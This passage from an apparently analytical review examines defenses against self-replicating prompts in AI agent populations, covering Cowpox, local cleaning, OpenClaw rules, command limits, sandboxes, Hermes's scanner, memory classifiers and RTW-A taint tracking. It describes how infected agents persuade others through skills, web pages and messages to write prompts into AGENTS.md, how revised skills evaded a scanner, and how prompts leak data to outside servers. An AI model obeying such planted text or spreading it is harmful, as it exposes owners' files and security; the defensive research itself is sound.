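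This design can work with a mediocre checker. The checker classified 84.7% of test answers correctly in one pass, and most of its mistakes were harmful answers that it let through. A protected agent usually meets the infected picture many times, so a miss often only delays detection. So few agents run the checker that false alarms are also rare across the population, though each one could release an unnecessary cure.

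Wu and colleagues also tested an adapted attack, in which the attacker had obtained the cure and used it to make a new infectious picture with a higher retrieval score. They released this picture at round 65, and the second outbreak peaked much lower than the first. They argue that the defender has the easier task because a cure only has to score well in retrieval, while an infectious picture also has to produce the harmful sentence. This result is encouraging, but the attack did not target the checker, which has to flag an infected picture before a cure can be made.

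### Diagnosing an agent by having it talk to itself

Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, designed a defense to find and delete the infected picture before an agent could pass it on. Every agent runs the defense, which needs no training and sends nothing to other agents.

Before a real chat, the agent plays several characters and simulates chats between them. Different characters normally choose different pictures and talk about different things. If the album contains an infectious picture, they tend to choose that one and repeat the same harmful sentence. The software measures the variety of pictures with entropy,

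entropy = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of simulated chats that used a given picture. Four chats about four different pictures give 1.39, and four about the same picture give 0. A second measure compares the wording of the chats. The software diagnoses an infection only if both measures fall below thresholds set in healthy populations.

The treatment depends on how recently the infection arrived. A sudden change in the simulated chats since the previous round suggests that the newest picture is responsible, so the software deletes that picture and the latest chat. Otherwise, it splits the album in half, repeats the diagnosis on each half and keeps splitting any half that looks infected. When a suspicious group has three or fewer pictures, the software deletes them all. In a ten-picture album with one infected picture, this also deletes one or two harmless pictures.

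That estimate is close to the result of a test with 1,000 agents, where the method removed 97.7% of infected pictures and kept 80.6% of harmless ones. Deleting the newer half of the album removed only 51.7% of the infected pictures.

In the main simulation, 4 of 128 agents started infected. In each of eight versions of the attack, at most seven agents (5.47%) ever showed symptoms, and in most versions none did. When Ma and colleagues ran Cowpox in the same setting, nearly all agents became infected at some point in every version.

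This comparison favors local cleaning because it runs on every agent, whereas Cowpox is meant for a defender who controls only a few. Local cleaning also had a chance to clean the first four agents before they had talked to anyone, so the runs with no infections mainly tested diagnosis rather than containment. A better test of containment started with up to 32 of the 128 agents infected. Infections rose briefly, and the method cleared them within two or three rounds.

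The full protection takes extra computing time and loses some harmless memories. Ma and colleagues used four characters per agent, which took twice as long as using one. Six characters took 3.1 times as long as one, and eight took 4.0 times as long. The one-character version also has to simulate chats, so the slowdown compared with undefended agents must be greater. They suggest running the simulations while agents are idle.

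In tests on 800 agents, the diagnosis caught 88% to 100% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of clean ones. At those false-positive rates, seven to nine agents in a healthy population of 128 would start an unnecessary cleaning every round, although the repeated checks might spare some of their pictures.

Ma and colleagues did not test an attack adapted to the defense. They argue that one would be hard to build, because an infectious picture spreads by making agents repeat themselves and the defense looks for that repetition. The paired-chat equation suggests that a picture could still spread with less repetition. With γ = 0.1, if a picture spread in only half of its opportunities, infections would still level off at 60% of the population, and the agents' chats would be considerably more varied.

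### When every agent retrieves the same picture

Ma and colleagues mainly object that Cowpox replaces one picture that every agent retrieves with another. Even if the new picture is harmless, it may be irrelevant to what an agent was asked. Wu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that protected agents tend to settle on one or two cures, which may make conversations monotonous.

Ma and colleagues measured this cost by comparing each population with a healthy one. The table shows their results for one attack on LLaVA-1.5 agents. The first column covers all 64 rounds, and the other two give averages. A larger shift means conversations moved further from their normal subjects, and a larger spread means they differed more from each other.

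| Population | Variety of retrieved pictures | Shift in subjects | Spread of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 100% | 0 | 0.51 |
| Infected, no defense | 27% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Cowpox | 42% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Local cleaning | 100% | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The infection also reduces variety, so the 42% alone doesn't show that the cure caused the loss. But only 7% of the agents with Cowpox were infected at round 24, and the cumulative figure still fell from 53% at round 32 to 42% at round 64. If the healthy population's variety stayed roughly constant, variety in the Cowpox population must have been about a third of normal in the second half of the run. The cure is a much more plausible cause of that later loss than the infection.

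The last column suggests otherwise. Conversations under Cowpox were about as varied as in a healthy population, perhaps because agents with different characters found different things to say about the same picture. Wu and colleagues also gave their agents requests from a standard set of image questions and had GPT-4o score the replies. Cowpox made almost no difference to the scores when there was no attack, and during an attack they eventually recovered. But scoring individual answers can't reveal whether all the agents are looking at the same picture. Sharing one picture would matter little in casual chat but a great deal if each agent were supposed to inspect a different photograph.

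Local cleaning did not always preserve variety either. In agents built on another model, InternVL2, the variety of retrieved pictures fell to 54% of normal by round 64, compared with 18% for Cowpox. No agent with local cleaning became infected in the matching infection test, so the loss may have come from unnecessary deletions or from chance. The comparison between models may also be unreliable, because the infection figures for InternVL2 and a third model, InstructBLIP, are identical in every column, both without a defense and with Cowpox, which suggests a copying error.

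So the objection holds for the pictures that agents retrieve, at least in this simulation. It is unknown whether this amounts to a serious loss of usefulness, because neither group gave its agents a shared job that required them to use different pictures.

### From pictures to text

Unlike a short chain of agents, these simulations can show how long a cure takes to appear, how many protected agents it needs, and how a defense can end an outbreak after nearly every agent is infected. The percentages apply less well to other settings because most runs used identical copies of one small model, any agent could meet any other, and the attacker knew the internal workings of both the model and the retrieval program.

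The larger difficulty is that a model usually rewrites text, whereas software copies a picture exactly. Gu and colleagues' text injection infected no agents. In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in agents with separate text memories. One agent tried to convince the rest of false claims, such as that a certain restaurant was the best in town. The attacker added a string of words that made the memory software likely to retrieve the claim, but the string was lost when agents repeated the claim in their own words. By the third retelling, the text had no retrieval advantage left.

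Men and colleagues then optimized the text to make models copy it. The table shows the highest share of test questions on which each version misled the agents, averaged over populations with different amounts of prior knowledge.

| Population | Text optimized for retrieval | Text also optimized for copying |
|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, all connected | 69% | 91% |
| 20 agents in a line | 21% | 44% |
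| 20 agents around one central agent | 20% | 39% |
| 100 agents, all connected | 32% | 85% |

The paired-chat equation leaves out both effects in this table. It keeps β constant, but ordinary text becomes less infectious with each retelling. It also assumes that agents meet at random, but a line or star network limits which agents each one can infect. Text that survives copying spreads more like the pictures, especially when all agents are connected. The Morris II email prompt is another example of such text, since models copied it almost perfectly for many hops.

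*Share-Borne AI Virus* found much weaker spread when the prompt had no help from an outside server. The prompt infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, but reached a second hop in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%, mainly because assistants left it out of the files they wrote. Even with the server's help, infections in the 30-agent populations grew steadily, by one new agent every two time steps. At that rate, a population ten times larger would take about ten times as long to infect, while under the logarithmic rule for paired chats it would take only a few more rounds.

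For the same reason, forecasts based on this kind of equation are weak evidence about text agents. Zhang and colleagues used a related model to project an OpenClaw outbreak, assuming that 5% of infections would be cleared each cycle. Their formula predicts that infection would level off at about 95% or higher, but they did not observe an outbreak of that size.

A spreading cure would be harder to make from text because it would have to survive rewording as well as the infection does, which would make it a self-replicating prompt too. Warned agents achieved something similar by persuading infected agents to rewrite their files, without a message designed to copy itself.

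Local cleaning may be easier to adapt, since an agent could simulate conversations about its text memories in the same way, but Ma and colleagues left text for future work. Their method would also have to cover more than memory, because in *Share-Borne AI Virus* an assistant whose memory had just been wiped could be reinfected by the next infected file it read. Simulated chats might also miss a prompt that activates only when the agent has a document to write.

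## Tests on working agent software: written rules, command limits and sandboxes

In working agent software, the files that can hold a self-replicating prompt also hold the agent's ordinary instructions, so a defender can't simply delete whatever agents keep repeating. Zhang and colleagues tested three other protections on unmodified copies of OpenClaw: written rules in the agent's own files, limits on the commands it could run, and a sandbox around its tools. The rules slowed the prompt's spread, the command limits barely affected it, and only the sandbox stopped it. The sandbox also blocked legitimate changes that the agent would normally save.

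### The attack on OpenClaw

In each trial, an infected agent tried to get a clean one to copy the prompt into AGENTS.md, the file of working rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. It shared a link to a web page, recommended a skill (an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace), or sent the instructions directly as a message. It had up to eight turns of conversation to persuade the clean agent and could start over twice if it failed.

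A trial counted as a success only if the prompt got through three stages. For persistence, it had to be in AGENTS.md after the conversation. For execution, the agent had to run a planted command after a restart, which the researchers confirmed by looking for a file that the command left on the host computer. For propagation, the agent had to include the prompt in its reply to a routine message in a new channel. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each combination of three routes, three planted commands and five models, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

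Attacks through skill packages succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Across the four models that the researchers later used to test defenses, allowing up to three attempts instead of one raised the success rate from about 47% to 65%. Limiting how often another agent can repeat a rejected request might therefore help, but the study didn't test such a limit.

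In 90 further trials, no infected agent removed the prompt from AGENTS.md, and it was still there after five restarts. Another test followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Chains that used skill packages averaged 4.8 hops. Those that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because the model had to write the prompt out again at each hop and the wording became vaguer.

### Three levels of written rules

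The rules came from templates and security guides that OpenClaw users had published. The first level covered general caution, such as treating links as potentially hostile and asking the owner before sending anything public. The second added a rule to treat text from web pages, emails and other users as data, never as instructions. The third also barred the agent from changing its own files in response to instructions in a message, web page or skill. The table shows the attack success rate for each level.

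| Route | No rules | General caution | Plus "outside text is data" | Plus a ban on changing own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill package | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| Overall | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

If each infected agent had five contacts, even the strictest rules would not end an outbreak. They would lower the reproduction number from 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 to 5 × 0.37 = 1.85, which is still above 1. The rules would be enough only if each infected agent had no more than two contacts.

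The figure of 1.85 may also be too low, because a trial counted as a success only if the planted command ran, and a prompt can spread without that. Without any defense, these four models met the full definition of success in 65% of trials but passed the prompt on in 76%. The results for the rules are not broken down by stage, so some agents that refused the command may still have spread the prompt. However, Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread on real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a strange request.

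Each level of rules had 180 trials, with only 20 for each combination of route and command, or 5 per model. The overall fall to 37% is much too large to be chance. For skill packages, the rate appeared to rise from 65% to 75% when the second level replaced the first. The researchers attribute this to the agent's trust in a prompt that is already in its own file, but with 60 trials per level, the rise could easily be chance.

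The researchers did not adapt the attack to the rules, so a determined attacker would probably do better than 37%. They also did not measure how much the rules hinder ordinary work. The first level requires the agent to summarize its plan before any multi-step task, which could become tiresome, and the third level could stop a legitimate skill from completing its setup.

### Why one warning worked so much better

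These results are puzzling because Papadopoulos and colleagues stopped almost all spread with a one-paragraph warning about self-replicating prompts. Both defenses were plain text that the agent loaded at startup, and Papadopoulos and colleagues modeled their test software on OpenClaw. The warning worked even against an attack adapted to it, while the rules did poorly against an attack that wasn't adapted to them.

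The models may account for much of the difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, while the rules were tested on MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. A hint may be enough to make some models refuse, even if others carry on despite a direct prohibition. Kimi-K2.5 resisted far better than MiniMax-M2.5 without any defense, so models probably also differ in how well they respond to a rule.

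The wording also differed. The warning describes a single telltale sign, a request to do something and pass it on, while the rules never mention copying. But the strictest rule does name the exact act the attack depends on, and the agent still changed its file in 37% of trials. This may be because agents have good reasons to edit their files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* includes an instruction to update that same file when they learn a lesson. A rule against such edits therefore conflicts with normal duties, whereas an agent that chats with strangers rarely has a legitimate reason to pass on their instructions.

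The attack route explains only part of the gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested nothing like the marketplace skills, which were the hardest route to block. But the strictest rules still let through an average of 30% of the other attacks, far more than the warning did.

Zhang and colleagues examined records of failed defenses and found that the model read the rule and the prompt in the same trusted file, gave them equal authority and followed the prompt because its steps were more concrete. This explanation could well explain why a saved prompt keeps working after a restart, but it can't explain why the agent saved the prompt in the first place, since the file then contained the rule but not the prompt.

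Neither study tested whether the wording or the model made the difference. Both included DeepSeek-V3.2, so an experimenter could give it the warning in OpenClaw and give Claude Haiku 4.5 the strict rules in the chain of meetings. If the warning worked on DeepSeek-V3.2, the wording would more likely explain the difference, and if it failed, the model would. OpenClaw also allowed three attempts, which complicates the comparison because a rule that holds the first time may not hold the third. For now, an operator shouldn't assume that the warning would work as well on other models as it did on Claude Haiku 4.5.

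### Agents that spread the prompt without running its command

OpenClaw can limit which commands an agent runs through the shell, the tool that gives it direct control of the computer. Zhang and colleagues tested turning the shell off and, separately, restricting it to an approved list of six commands that display files, count their contents or show the date. Both settings blocked all three planted commands, so they reported the results together. Each figure for the two controls in the table comes from 180 trials on the four models.

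| Stage | No controls | Command limits | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Execution | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Command limits brought the overall success rate to zero only because an attack had to complete all three stages to count as a success. The prompt still got into AGENTS.md in 75% of trials, and the agent passed it on in 70% of trials. An agent doesn't need the shell for either step, because OpenClaw has separate tools for editing files and sending messages. With five contacts, a propagation rate of 70% gives a reproduction number of about 3.5, compared with 3.8 without any limits. Command limits and the sandbox were not equally good at containing the prompt, even though they look that way in the bottom row.

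Command limits are still worth having, because an agent that spreads a prompt without running its command does less damage to its owner's computer. But if the owner later adds the blocked command to the approved list, perhaps for an unrelated task, the saved instruction can run at the next restart. An attacker could also choose a harm that doesn't need the shell, such as revealing private information in a message. One of the three planted instructions was supposed to fetch further orders from a web address without using the shell, but in the defense tests it used a shell command. The absence of executions in those tests is therefore little evidence about attacks that avoid the shell.

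Infected agents that show no symptoms are also harder to clear from a large network. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents carry a prompt, an operator has to reset most of them at the same time, or the remaining infected agents will reinfect the others. Command limits remove the most noticeable sign that an agent needs resetting.

The command limits could make an agent much less useful. An agent with that six-command list can't test the code it has just written, install a program or convert a document. This would matter little for an assistant that mostly answers messages, but a great deal for a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure these effects.

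### What the sandbox stopped

In the sandbox, every tool ran inside a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. An agent could still follow the prompt and edit a file called AGENTS.md, but the edit stayed in the container, and the software discarded it when the session ended. The next session loaded the original file from the host computer, so the prompt did not persist, and the agent received no instruction to run the command or pass the prompt on.

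This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so the small number of trials matters less than it does for the written rules. For a defense that depends on judgment, five failed attacks on one model would be weak evidence, since an attack that works 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Zhang and colleagues argue that more trials couldn't change the sandbox result, because the container blocks the edit whatever the model does. They are right about the edit, but this doesn't show that the sandbox blocks every way for the prompt to spread.

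The sandbox's main gap is forwarding within a single session, because the prompt stays in the model's input and the agent can still send messages until the session ends. The propagation test used a new channel, and its software handled each message as a separate one-turn session, so an agent had little chance to forward the prompt before the sandbox discarded it. A real group chat can go on for hours. Suppose Ana's assistant reads an infected message and writes to three other assistants before the session ends, each with a 0.4 chance of taking up the prompt. The reproduction number is then 1.2, and the outbreak grows even though every assistant starts the next day with clean files. If Ana's assistant writes to only one other, the number is 0.4.

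The zero for execution also means only that the researchers found no traces of the planted command on the host computer, where a sandboxed command can't leave any. A command could have run inside the container during the first conversation without being recorded. This matters when the container holds something of value, and an owner who wants useful work from an agent has to give it access to some real files.

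The result also depends on settings. The sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* page describes it as an imperfect security boundary that materially limits access to files and programs. The main OpenClaw program and any tools the owner has exempted run outside the container. According to OpenClaw's *Workspace access* page, the owner can also choose how much of the agent's real workspace the container exposes. The default setting hides it and gives the tools a separate workspace. A second setting lets the tools read the real files but not change them, and a third lets them do both, which would allow the prompt to write to AGENTS.md again.

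Even the default may retain more than the tested version did, because OpenClaw now creates one container per agent, not one per session, unless the owner changes the setting. A prompt saved in the separate workspace wouldn't alter the real startup files, but a later session in the same container might find and read it. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, prompts stored outside the startup file still spread, but much less often. Another setting puts all sandboxed sessions in a single shared container, where one agent could leave a file that another finds. An owner who wants the protection that Zhang and colleagues measured should choose a new container for each session and keep sandboxed sessions from accessing the real workspace.

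### What the sandbox also throws away

A sandbox that discards every edit removes useful instructions along with planted ones. OpenClaw's template instructs agents to record their owner's preferences, important decisions, lessons from mistakes and practical details such as device names. If Ana tells her assistant to send the minutes to Ben from now on, the assistant is supposed to write that down. Because the sandbox hides the real workspace, the note never reaches the files that OpenClaw loads at startup, and Ana may have to repeat the request each day.

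Some of the loss goes unnoticed. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save anything worth keeping before it condenses the rest. According to a copy of OpenClaw's memory documentation on Hugging Face, it skips this step if a sandboxed session can't write to the real workspace. Zhang and colleagues did not give their agents ordinary work that depended on memory, so the size of this loss is unknown.

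A compromise is to sandbox only some sessions. OpenClaw has a mode that runs group chats and other channels inside the sandbox and leaves the owner's main conversation outside it. This would let Ana, but not strangers, teach her assistant new habits, and would probably have blocked the group-chat attack in these trials. It would not stop an attack through the tea rota, because Ana asks her assistant to read the rota in the main conversation, where it can access all her files.

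Another option is to leave ordinary notes writable but require the owner's approval for any change to the startup files. The agent would stay more useful than in a complete sandbox, but the prompt could still persist in the notes, and the owner would have to recognize a bad edit. Zhang and colleagues tested neither compromise. They recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, which makes sense for agents that talk to strangers but is harder to justify for a private assistant valued mainly for its memory.

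### Hermes Agent and its scanner

To test whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues repeated the skill attack on Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed independently. Hermes scans each skill at installation using more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original versions of all three planted commands in every attempt. After the researchers revised the skills, it flagged none of them.

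The revised attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for skill packages on OpenClaw with the same model. Part of the difference probably comes from how Hermes loads skills. At startup, the model receives only a short description of each skill and must request the rest when a task calls for it, so a planted instruction can go unread for a long time. This delay is a useful side effect of loading less text, and unlike the scanner, it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

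It was not enough to contain the prompt, which agents passed on in 78% of trials. With five contacts per agent, that rate would give a reproduction number of 3.9. The comparison with OpenClaw is imperfect because the researchers changed both the attack and the software. They could not test the web route because the experiment ran on a private network, and Hermes blocks addresses on private networks. A page on the public internet might have got through.

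### When files are the only link

The OpenClaw agents in these trials could talk to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, tested OpenClaw assistants that had no chat channels, so its results bear on whether closing those channels would solve the problem. Shared files were the assistants' only link, and each assistant acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit one.

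The experimenters built 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people. The workplaces covered customer support, software engineering and healthcare, and the households covered matters such as social gatherings and personal planning. Each run started with one infected file. They then built three larger environments, each with 30 people and three infected files. The table shows the share of assistants that took up the prompt's goal.

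| Model | Average in the 36 smaller environments | Range in the three larger environments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% |

The larger environments started with more infected files and ran for about three times as long or more, so size alone may not explain the higher figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6. Each model also had only one run in each of the three environments. Still, private memories and the absence of direct messages did not keep a prompt contained, even with the most resistant of the four models.

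Most of the goals in these runs were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the experimenters replaced them with instructions that would damage security, such as hiding alerts or sending data to an outsider, the prompt infected at least one GPT-5.6 Luna assistant in 56% of runs, down from 80%, and reached a fourth hop in 8%, down from 24%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of runs with at least one infection fell only from 100% to 94%. A model's tendency to avoid harm therefore gives some protection against spread, but the amount depends heavily on the model.

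It was hard to predict which environments were at risk. The proportion of assistants infected had almost no correlation with the size of the group or the number of people each user shared files with. This doesn't fit the simple formula in which spread depends on the number of contacts. It seems to matter more which files the prompt gets into and who reads them, so a general limit on file sharing might be very disruptive and achieve little.

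### Blocking the outside connection

The main attack was vulnerable because it relied on the attacker's server to restore the prompt in each new file. Blocking unapproved addresses would therefore interrupt the spread. It would also keep users' files from the attacker; between 96% and 100% of infected assistants, depending on the model, uploaded at least one file.

OpenClaw's tool for fetching web pages is on by default and blocks only private and internal addresses, so the assistants in these runs could reach any public server. OpenClaw's container would probably have stopped the uploads, because it has no network connection unless the owner adds one. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes NemoClaw and IronClaw, two security systems for OpenClaw that also restrict the addresses an agent can contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests using a list of approved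 addresses or asking the user's permission before the first upload to a new address, but it tests neither.

The closest evidence comes from a version of the attack that did not use a server. The experimenters ran it twice in each of 30 environments, with assistants built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompt spread weakly, and an average of 21% of assistants adopted both the goal and the instruction to pass it on. Infected assistants omitted the prompt from 32% of their files at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, they usually copied the spreading instruction word for word.

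Spread without a server also depended on the kind of work. The prompt reached a second hop in 50% of the healthcare runs but only 10% of the personal planning runs. The experimenters suggest that prompts survive more easily in structured briefings, such as notes for the next shift. If so, banning outside connections would leave a hospital at greater risk than a household.

These figures can't show how much a network block would help, because the experimenters never ran the same model both with and without the server. Without a server, a chain of DeepSeek-V4-Flash assistants had about a 73% chance of continuing at each hop. With a server, the figure was 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the server seems to have made either a large difference or none, depending on which model is compared. The experimenters also searched only briefly for a good prompt. None of the revised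 prompts did better than the starting version, so they used that one, and they treat the results as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

Isolation has a more basic limit when assistants share files. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* warns that a sandbox can't prevent every hidden side effect within the permissions it grants. For example, if Ana wants her assistant to share meeting minutes with Ben, the sandbox has to let the minutes out, along with any self-replicating prompt in a note at the bottom.

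### Checking what an assistant saves

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested only one defense, the classifier for new memories. The experimenters first asked it a general question about signs of prompt injection. It flagged all 104 infected memory lists and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 lists with harmless instructions added, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When the experimenters instead asked whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user, the false alarms fell from 24 to 4.

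The improvement came entirely from a better question. Like tagging, it relies on the idea that the source of an instruction matters more than its tone. The general version of the question also caught all 12 lists in which another model had paraphrased the planted instructions, but it missed four of five false beliefs saved without any instruction to spread them. Such a belief can't drive an outbreak in the same way, but it can still mislead the assistant's owner.

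The classifier looks accurate enough to help contain an outbreak. In the 30-agent environments, agents infected early on each infected at most 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, so a defense would have to stop just over half of those transmissions to bring the reproduction number below one. But the experimenters tested the classifier only on memory lists from finished runs, not during an outbreak, and they did not adapt the attack to it. An assistant that reads the rota and types up the minutes in a single session might also copy the note across without saving it to memory, and a memory check would then miss it.

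## A proof and a small trial: blocking the path from stored text to action

A check on new memories covers only one of the places where an agent can keep a note. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, Zha and Wang proposed a defense called RTW-A. It labels untrusted text wherever the text goes, which security researchers call taint tracking, and removes an agent's riskier powers once the agent has read any. Zha and Wang proved that the design stops self-replicating prompts if the software around the model catches every relevant read and action, and they tried it on one agent framework. They gave much less evidence for their claim that agents could carry on with normal work.

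### From a stored note to a risky action

The agents in this study run continuously. Their software wakes them at set intervals and loads certain files into the model's input, so an infected file can make an agent act without anyone sending it another message. The attacks required untrusted text to enter a persistent file, the software to later load that file into the model's input, and the model to then take a risky action. Days could pass between these steps.

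RTW-A depends on its definitions of these events. A file is tainted if its current version came from outside, if an attacker controls it, or if a model wrote it after reading untrusted text. An exposed read puts the file's contents, or a free-form summary of them, into the model's input. An ordinary program that opens the file and reports only an error code doesn't count. A high-risk action is one that could preserve the text's influence, put it into effect or spread it, such as messaging another agent, running a shell command or changing a file that loads automatically.

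With W for a tainted write, R for an exposed read and A for a high-risk action, the formal condition is

¬∃ f, t₁, t₂, t₃: W(f, t₁) ∧ R(f, t₂) ∧ A(t₃) ∧ t₁ < t₂ < t₃.

Taken literally, the formula forbids every high-risk action after an exposed read of a file that had already received tainted text, including actions that have nothing to do with what the agent read. Zha and Wang describe a narrower aim of stopping actions that the tainted text drives. But no general procedure can decide whether a text influenced a model's choice, so RTW-A treats all of the model's later actions as suspect until something clears the label.

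### Why switching off permissions is not enough

A simpler defense would be to take away the permissions that a prompt needs. Zha and Wang tested this on one framework.

| Permissions | Prompt persisted in a file | Prompt spread to another agent |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging off | Yes | No |
| File writing off | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

Only the minimal setting stopped both, and it also stopped the agent from doing its job. The results are reported only as yes or no, without the number of attempts.

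Turning off file writing, like using a sandbox, keeps the prompt from persisting, but the agent still passed it on. This supports the worry that a sandboxed agent could forward a prompt before its session ends. Turning off messaging stops the agent from forwarding the prompt, but the prompt is still there when the owner turns messaging back on.

A fixed permission can't separate good uses from bad ones, so RTW-A makes permissions depend on what the agent has read.

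### Four controls

RTW-A is named after its rule for stored files. The software does not show the model a tainted file while the model still has its high-risk powers. Ana's assistant could give up those powers and read the rota, or have an ordinary program check the rota's format and report the result.

Sealed configuration prevents an agent from changing the files that define its identity and policies while it runs. An administrator has to install any update through a separate, trusted channel. This would have blocked the edits to AGENTS.md in the OpenClaw trials, but also the useful lessons that OpenClaw agents are supposed to record there. Sealing these files alone would leave a large gap, because models obeyed planted text more often when it came from files loaded as part of the user's request, such as lists of scheduled tasks, than when it came from files in the system prompt. RTW-A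 lets agents write such task notes only for a limited time, and the notes can't contain future tool calls.

A checkpoint controls what enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent can save anything to a store of candidate memories, but the software never loads that store automatically. A candidate enters trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and stays within limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime. The check rejects free-form instructions for the future, as well as commands and rules about contacting outsiders. "Ana's team meets on Tuesdays" might get through, but "always send the minutes to Ben" probably wouldn't. Zha and Wang accept that this makes memory less expressive.

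The last control covers outside material that an agent has to read, such as emails, web pages and messages from other agents. Reading it marks the model's current state as contaminated. The model can still summarize, classify and extract information, and it can write ordinary files, which are also marked as contaminated. But the software refuses high-risk actions or asks for approval until it wipes the model's context or a check outside the model removes the mark.

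### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, attacker-controlled text can't complete the chain of write, read and risky action through any sequence of agents or files. The proof has two cases.

In one case, the prompt comes back through a file. Something must have written tainted text to that file earlier, so the file carries the label and the software blocks the exposed read. Copying the text through several files doesn't help the attacker, because each copy inherits the label.

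In the other case, the prompt first arrives from outside, perhaps in an email, so the software has no earlier file write to act on. The model becomes contaminated when it reads the prompt, and the software then blocks any high-risk action that would save or send the prompt.

The rule about actions provides most of the protection. A tainted file contaminates a model just as an email does, so refusing high-risk actions would break the chain in both cases. The rule about reads adds a second barrier if the software misses an action. It also keeps an agent from losing the ability to take high-risk actions because it opened the wrong file.

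None of this requires the model to recognize an attack, so a more persuasive prompt gains nothing. The proof relies instead on assumptions about the software:

- The software intercepts every exposed read and every high-risk action. If a shell command can open files without the software noticing, the guarantee fails.
- Everything a contaminated model writes stays tainted, however harmless it looks, until something outside the model clears it.
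- Labels last across sessions and stay with a file even if its name changes.
- The software can tell clean files from outside ones when it starts.

The second assumption is hard to meet because agents constantly rewrite what they read. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, showed how a summary can lose its source. An agent could turn a web page's suggestion to resume a certain workflow into a memory that the user has such a workflow. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, 93.3% of the attacks in a synthetic test led to an unauthorized high-risk action. None did when the software kept the origin labels outside the text and required recorded confirmation for such actions. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar weakness in tools. False information that passed through a trusted tool misled the agent every time if it inherited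 the tool's trusted status, but never if it kept its original label.

The theorem covers only agents that run RTW-A, and most populations would also include agents that don't. The reproduction number in the undefended OpenClaw trials was 3.8. If protected agents never pass a prompt on and agents meet at random, protecting half of the agents would lower that number to 1.9, and about 74% would need protection to bring it below one.

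### A trial with few numbers

Zha and Wang ran their attacks on three frameworks, which they did not name, to give the developers time to fix the problems. They tested RTW-A on one of the three, and it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated. The software prevented scheduled loading of tainted files, rejected changes to the configuration, kept planted text out of trusted memory and stopped agents from forwarding the prompt.

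Caution on the models' part is unlikely to explain this result. Without the defense, both models in the trial, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the prompt every time, and chains reached three hops.

The paper doesn't give the number of defended runs or describe an attack adapted to RTW-A. A useful adapted attack would look for reads and actions that the software fails to intercept, which repeating the known attacks can't reveal. Zha and Wang also withheld figures for the delay that RTW-A adds, the patches and the policy tables until the disclosure process was complete. The policy tables would be especially informative, because an agent's usefulness depends on which actions count as high-risk. At the end of May 2026, the paper was still in its first version, and no independent replication appears to have followed.

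### Reading an email and answering it

Zha and Wang report that agents with RTW-A kept handling requests, reading files, updating memory and sending messages. They don't list the tasks or give a completion rate, so the best way to test the claim is to check it against their own rules.

Suppose Ben emails Ana to ask whether she can buy the milk, and Ana tells her assistant to read the email and reply. The email comes from outside, so reading it contaminates the model. The assistant can still draft an answer, but sending it is a high-risk action, so the software has to refuse or ask Ana first. According to the paper, agents could still send messages that someone had authorized, and the software denied only actions that completed the chain or followed outside contamination. But Ana authorized this reply, and it also follows outside contamination. She can approve it with a click, but her assistant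 can no longer handle her email without her.

Treating Ana's request as approval would bring back the danger. The software could ensure that the reply goes only to Ben, but the assistant might still copy a note from the email into the reply. It would be safer to have a separate program reduce the email to one of a few fixed meanings, such as "asks Ana to buy milk", and pass only that to the assistant. RTW-A allows this kind of bounded extraction. It would suit routine questions but not an email that needs a thoughtful answer.

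Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that similar strict policies, including those of the CaMeL system, have lowered task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30%.

In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) ran the closest thing to an outside test of RTW-A. They built a simple stand-in for defenses that taint a model's whole context, though they state that it doesn't reimplement RTW-A. The stand-in blocked all three attacks and allowed all four harmless workflows, but none of those workflows needed a sensitive action based on untrusted text. When they then tried 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers and emails, with trusted and untrusted text in the same context, the stand-in blocked all of them.

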